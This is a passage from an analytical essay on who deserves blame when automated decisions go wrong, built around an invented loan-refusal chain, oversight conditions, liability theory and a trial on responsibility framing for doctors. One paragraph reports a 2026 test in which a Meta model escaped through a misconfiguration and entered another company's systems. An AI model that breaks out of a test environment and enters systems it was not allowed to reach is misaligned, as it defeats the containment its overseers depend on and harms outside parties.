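A written assurance that the refusal was lawful might protect the loan officer in court, but it would not let him approve the loan. He could still be blamed for a result he had no power to change. The bank could correct that by giving him enough information and control to deserve the blame he gets. Alternatively, the bank and the companies upstream could take responsibility for what he cannot prevent.

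### What a worker needs to stop a bad decision

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person who oversees an automated system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. She has causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
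2. She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it.
3. She has self-control, meaning that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
4. She has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

Causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The loan officer's referral form is a pseudo-option if head office returns every file unread. Partial knowledge can be enough for epistemic access. If the officer knew only that the model does badly with short credit histories, he could pick out the files worth referring without understanding how it calculates a score.

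Self-control depends partly on the job. If supervising a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the supervisor lacks self-control, and whoever designed the job has made the oversight ineffective. This probably does not excuse Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because her intentions seem to have failed before boredom could set in.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, which they sum up as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A bank that meets these three conditions for its loan officer therefore also makes him responsible for refusals he could have prevented. This doesn't relieve the bank of responsibility, since both can be responsible for the same harm.

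Some measures that help meet one condition make another harder to meet. An overseer who has to explain her decisions may pay closer attention, but she may stop overriding the system if each override requires a report. Duties can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to keep a hiring system fair and also invite only the best candidates. A loan officer whose bonus depends on few defaults faces the same conflict when he is supposed to approve applicants whom the model underrates.

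More control does not always produce better decisions either. Sterz and colleagues describe research in which a program proposes a set of answers that very probably contains the right one, and a person chooses if there is more than one. For some tasks, the person and program together were more accurate when the person could choose only from that set. But limiting people's choices can also change how they see their own part. In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

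The four conditions are a definition, so they don't show how many real jobs could meet them. Employers can influence even the last condition, good intentions, to some extent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the conditions to the design of oversight work, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

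### Tracking and tracing

A related idea, meaningful human control, comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to systems of people and machines. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed.

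Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. We can test this on the invented bank by changing one fact and seeing whether the result changes. If the applicant had defaulted on every loan she took abroad, she would still have scored 580, because the model has no field for foreign records. The refusal therefore does not track her foreign repayment record, which is the best evidence of whether she would repay.

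The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its capabilities and possible effects. The developer might meet this condition, since it knew the model's weakness and could easily imagine what a low score does to an applicant. A system can therefore satisfy tracing even if the person who signs the decisions understands almost nothing about it, so tracing alone would not protect that person from blame.

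Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the requirement that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. They apply it to an employer that uses AI to score video interviews and sets a passing mark, but nobody explains the scores. A manager who signs off the recommendations has the authority to reject them, but she has lost the ability to use it well. The loan officer, by contrast, can read foreign repayment records but has no authority to act on them. Training would help the manager, and a change in the rules would help the officer.

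Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want designers to define the situations in which a system *ought* to operate, as well as those in which it can. A credit model could decline to score anyone with less than two years of history and pass the file to a person. That would help the applicant more than a warning in a test report, though it would mean extra work at every branch. They admit that these boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morals.

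### Telling doctors who is responsible

Both sets of conditions concern what a worker can know and do. A simpler approach is to leave the worker's job alone and tell her how much of the responsibility is hers. Liu and Wu tested this with licensed hospital doctors in China in a randomised trial, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026. They randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks.

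Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise the original diagnosis if the two differed. The groups differed only in what they were told, at the start and again before the final diagnosis, about how the doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility.

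| Group | How it divided responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | The doctor bears all of it | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | The two sides share it equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | Reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they bore all the responsibility did not detectably change their accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Sharing responsibility equally may have made them less accurate (*p* = 0.07), and it clearly made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points.

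Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses more often than the others did, yet the equal group had the worst results and the dynamic group had the best. Liu and Wu suspect that doctors who share responsibility leave part of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure this. They also do not report how often the AI was right, so it is hard to tell whether the equal group was following bad advice.

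The trial has other weaknesses. The four groups ended up with exactly 24 doctors each, which simple randomisation followed by exclusions would produce only about once in a thousand trials. The platform may have balanced the groups in a way the paper does not describe. The reminder about responsibility may also have worked just by making doctors think again. A fifth group that saw only "please check your diagnosis" would have tested this.

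The confidence figures are also less useful than they look. For the gap to average 0.04 over single cases, doctors would have had to be almost certain whenever they were right and have almost no confidence whenever they were wrong, so Liu and Wu probably compared each doctor's average confidence with her share of correct answers. A doctor can do well on that measure without knowing which of her diagnoses are wrong, and she needs to know that to choose which recommendations to overrule.

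Still, the result for full responsibility counts against the forward-looking argument that blaming workers makes them more careful. But nobody in the trial risked a lawsuit, and a real threat might work better than a sentence on a screen. No group was told that the developers bore all the responsibility, so the trial did not test moving it upstream.

### Making the party that can prevent the harm answer for it

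People are more likely to prevent a harm if they have to pay for it. The developer of the credit model loses nothing when the model rejects a creditworthy applicant, so it has little financial reason to fix the model. If the developer had to pay for these rejections, it would fix the model whenever the fix cost less than the harm. The law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the best party to hold liable is usually the one that can avoid the harm most cheaply, which he called the "cheapest cost avoider".

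If the model wrongly turns away 200 newcomers a year across all the banks that use it, and each pays €3,000 more elsewhere, applicants lose €600,000 a year.

- The developer could add a field for foreign repayment records for €50,000.
- The banks could have their head offices review all 2,000 newcomers a year whom the model refuses. At €60 a file, this would cost €120,000 every year.
- The loan officers could refer more files, but only as many as head office is willing to read.

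If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will repair the fault. If the banks have to pay, they will review the files, or share the cost of the repair once they learn of the fault. Disciplining officers might lead to a few more referrals, but the applicants would still bear most of the €600,000 in harm.

In theory, the banks could buy the repair without any help from the law. But Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the party that depends less on the other has the stronger position. A provider with many customers hardly needs any one of them, but a customer's whole business may depend on the provider. Providers can therefore impose standard contracts that disclaim responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that rules that hold downstream companies accountable for a system's design can end up shielding the company that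 designed it. They were criticising a draft of the EU's AI Act, and the final version requires suppliers to give more help.

The incentive can backfire if responsibility depends on what a party actually knew. A developer that answers only for known faults does better by testing less. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a similar problem for companies that use AI. If one regulator makes a company monitor its system, other regulators can use the results as evidence that the company knew of a fault. Responsibility therefore has to cover what a party *should* have found out, or it has to be strict, so that the party is liable whether or not it was at fault. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already led people to argue for strict liability for algorithmic systems.

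Strict liability makes somebody pay without claiming that they deserve blame, so it needs a justification other than fairness between wrongdoers. One justification is the incentive it creates to prevent errors, but that incentive can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. A developer that had to pay for every wrong refusal might forbid banks to use its model for newcomers, and small lenders that could not afford to assess newcomers by hand might then turn them all away.

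### When no one has the whole picture

The €50,000 repair depends on the developer knowing about the problem and how to fix it. The developer does in the invented example, but in many real chains the knowledge is divided. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes, developers know their model's limits and the ways it has failed in tests, but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt the model for an industry are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own setting best but may know nothing about the limits that others discovered. The people at each stage therefore tend to have either the knowledge or the control needed to address a particular harm, but seldom both.

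The credit model could easily have had a fault of this kind. Suppose the developer tests it on applicants in one country, where it works well, and honestly reports this. A bank that lends mostly to newcomers then buys the model. The bank knows its customers and the developer knows its data, but neither can predict the wrong refusals until one shares what it knows with the other. Moving all responsibility to the developer would make it answer for a use it could not foresee.

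Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along the chain. A company generally knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs in turn, but often nothing beyond that. They argue that in many cases nobody can reliably assess a system's risks, because nobody knows enough about both how it was built and how people use it. The problem gets worse when providers run the system on their own computers and update it after customers have bought access, because a bank's careful check in March may not hold in June.

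*Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of language models, which companies steer with system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). Each organisation in a chain can add its own prompts but can see only those. A developer's instruction to be cautious about money and a bank's instruction to be brief might both be sensible, yet together they could make the model refuse requests without explanation. Each company could then show that its own instruction was reasonable.

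*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* nevertheless keeps the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, because it governs the setting in which the AI acts. Other parties would be responsible in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility after a failure, but it gives the user little guidance beforehand about which tests it should run. More practically, the paper suggests that regulators advise users on what to ask suppliers, and that users set technical limits on what an AI can do instead of reviewing its decisions afterwards. A user could write the questions into its contract, but suppliers guard their secrets, and the user has to know roughly what is wrong before it can ask for the right document.

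A 2026 test of an AI model had a similar division of control and information. Meta said a contractor's misconfiguration had let a Meta model enter another company's systems. If so, the contractor controlled the settings that should have kept the model inside the test, and was best placed to notice that they were wrong. Meta chose the contractor, decided whether to hand over the model, and could have insisted on proof that the test was sealed before it began. It was probably also better placed than the contractor to know what the model would do if it found a way out. The company whose systems the model entered controlled only its own defences.

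Even if the misconfiguration directly caused the entry, blame depends on whether Meta had told the contractor what the model could do and on whose job it was to check the settings. A contractor who knew the model could break into systems and left the connection open would deserve much of the blame. If Meta had said nothing about this, the contractor would look more like the loan officer who never saw the test report.

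### Does the receiver always have the last word?

Promise theory supports the opposite answer. It dates from 2004, grew out of software for managing data centres, and describes how independent agents, human or machine, cooperate. Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. A sender can offer a result, but the offer has no effect unless the receiver accepts it.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, draws the Downstream Principle from this: the agents who receive an offer have "the ultimate power of decision over the outcome". He writes that responsibility for outcomes generally flows downstream. If a supplier lets its customer down, the customer has only its own policy to blame, because it could have found a second supplier or planned for the failure. He thinks blaming a chatbot for a bad answer is no more useful than blaming a newspaper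 for bad news.

This is a fair description of the bank. It chose the model, could have compared it with another, and set the cutoff at 600 points. A bank that blames the vendor for every bad refusal ignores its own decision to rely on the score. The principle also suits a person who asks a chatbot a question at home and can get a second opinion elsewhere.

It fits the loan officer badly by Burgess's own definitions. He ties causal responsibility to the freedom to get the same service from somebody else, and says an agent with no alternative to an upstream promise has in effect given up its independence. The officer cannot order a second score from another company, so by that definition he has little causal responsibility for relying on this one, although he is downstream of it.

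The applicant is even further downstream, but a receiver can only turn things down, so she cannot accept a loan that the bank never offered. If the last receiver always had the power to decide, she would be the most responsible for the bank's refusal. The officer's veto, when he has one, is more useful because it can stop a refusal. But he still needs to know which refusals to stop, and Burgess's principle doesn't specify who should tell him.

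Burgess treats moral responsibility as a human judgement about intentions that his theory cannot formalise. His principle therefore supports holding the receiver responsible for choosing to rely on a supplier, but it does not show that the receiver deserves blame for everything that follows.

### A worked check of the lending chain

Anyone can check a decision chain for mismatches by listing what each party knows, what it can change and what people would blame it for. The result for the invented loan refusal looks like this.

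| Party | Knows | Can change | Would get blamed for | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the model underrates people with short credit histories | The model and its warnings | Nothing, unless somebody finds the test report | Knowledge and control without blame |
| Vendor | Part of the test results; complaints from banks | The brochure, the contract and which banks it sells to | Perhaps the word "validated" | Some knowledge and control, little blame |
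| Bank managers | Overall refusal and default rates | The threshold, the override rules and the choice of model | "Bank policy", in general terms | Control without the knowledge they could have asked for |
| Loan officer | The applicant's foreign records; a pattern of sound newcomers who fail | Whether to refer a file | The refusal | Blame and useful knowledge, with little control |
| Applicant | Her own history | Errors in her data | Her "poor score" | Bears the loss, with no way to use what she knows |

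The officer and the developer each hold half of the evidence of the fault, but nobody has given either of them a reason or a way to contact the other, so it goes uncorrected.

The bank could move control down by letting its officers approve loans of up to €10,000 for applicants with less than two years of local history, if five years of foreign records show no missed payments. The change would have to meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

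1. For causal power, the officer's approval must release the money. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to run AI systems that write code, distinguishes a review that merely records a rejection while the software carries on from a gate that changes what happens next. The bank can tell which one it has by entering an approval for a fictional applicant who scores 580 and seeing whether the system pays out.
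2. For epistemic access, the bank asks the vendor for the model's known weaknesses and puts a warning on the officer's screen whenever an applicant's history is short.
3. For self-control, it gives him time. If he sees two such applicants a day and reading their records takes half an hour each, his daily target has to shrink by an hour's worth of files.
4. For fitting intentions, it leaves defaults on these loans out of his bonus, as long as he followed the rule.

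The applicant would then get her loan the day she asked for it. If the officer refused her without opening her records, he would deserve most of the blame, and the bank could fairly discipline him.

The bank could instead move responsibility up by leaving the officer's powers alone and changing who answers for the result. It would state in the refusal letter that a model and a head-office rule had produced the decision, and name a manager obliged to reply to complaints. It would also promise not to discipline officers for refusals that followed the rule. Its contract would require the vendor to disclose known weaknesses and to pay for wrong refusals caused by a fault that the vendor knew about or should have found. The vendor would need the same terms from the developer, or it would end up paying for faults the developer hadn't disclosed.

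The officer would still need a duty to report the pattern he has noticed, and the developer would need a duty to answer him. Without these duties, the bank would relieve the officer of blame but lose the only evidence that comes from the branch.

Moving responsibility up would probably come too late for this applicant, but it could lead the developer to fix the model for every bank that uses it. Moving control down helps her at once, but every other bank would have to make the same change. Here that change is unusually easy, because the officer already has the records and needs little besides permission. The code reviewer who faced 200 changes a day already has permission to reject any of them but lacks the time to review them all. If the company won't hire more reviewers, it should hold the manager who set that number responsible for the changes nobody read.
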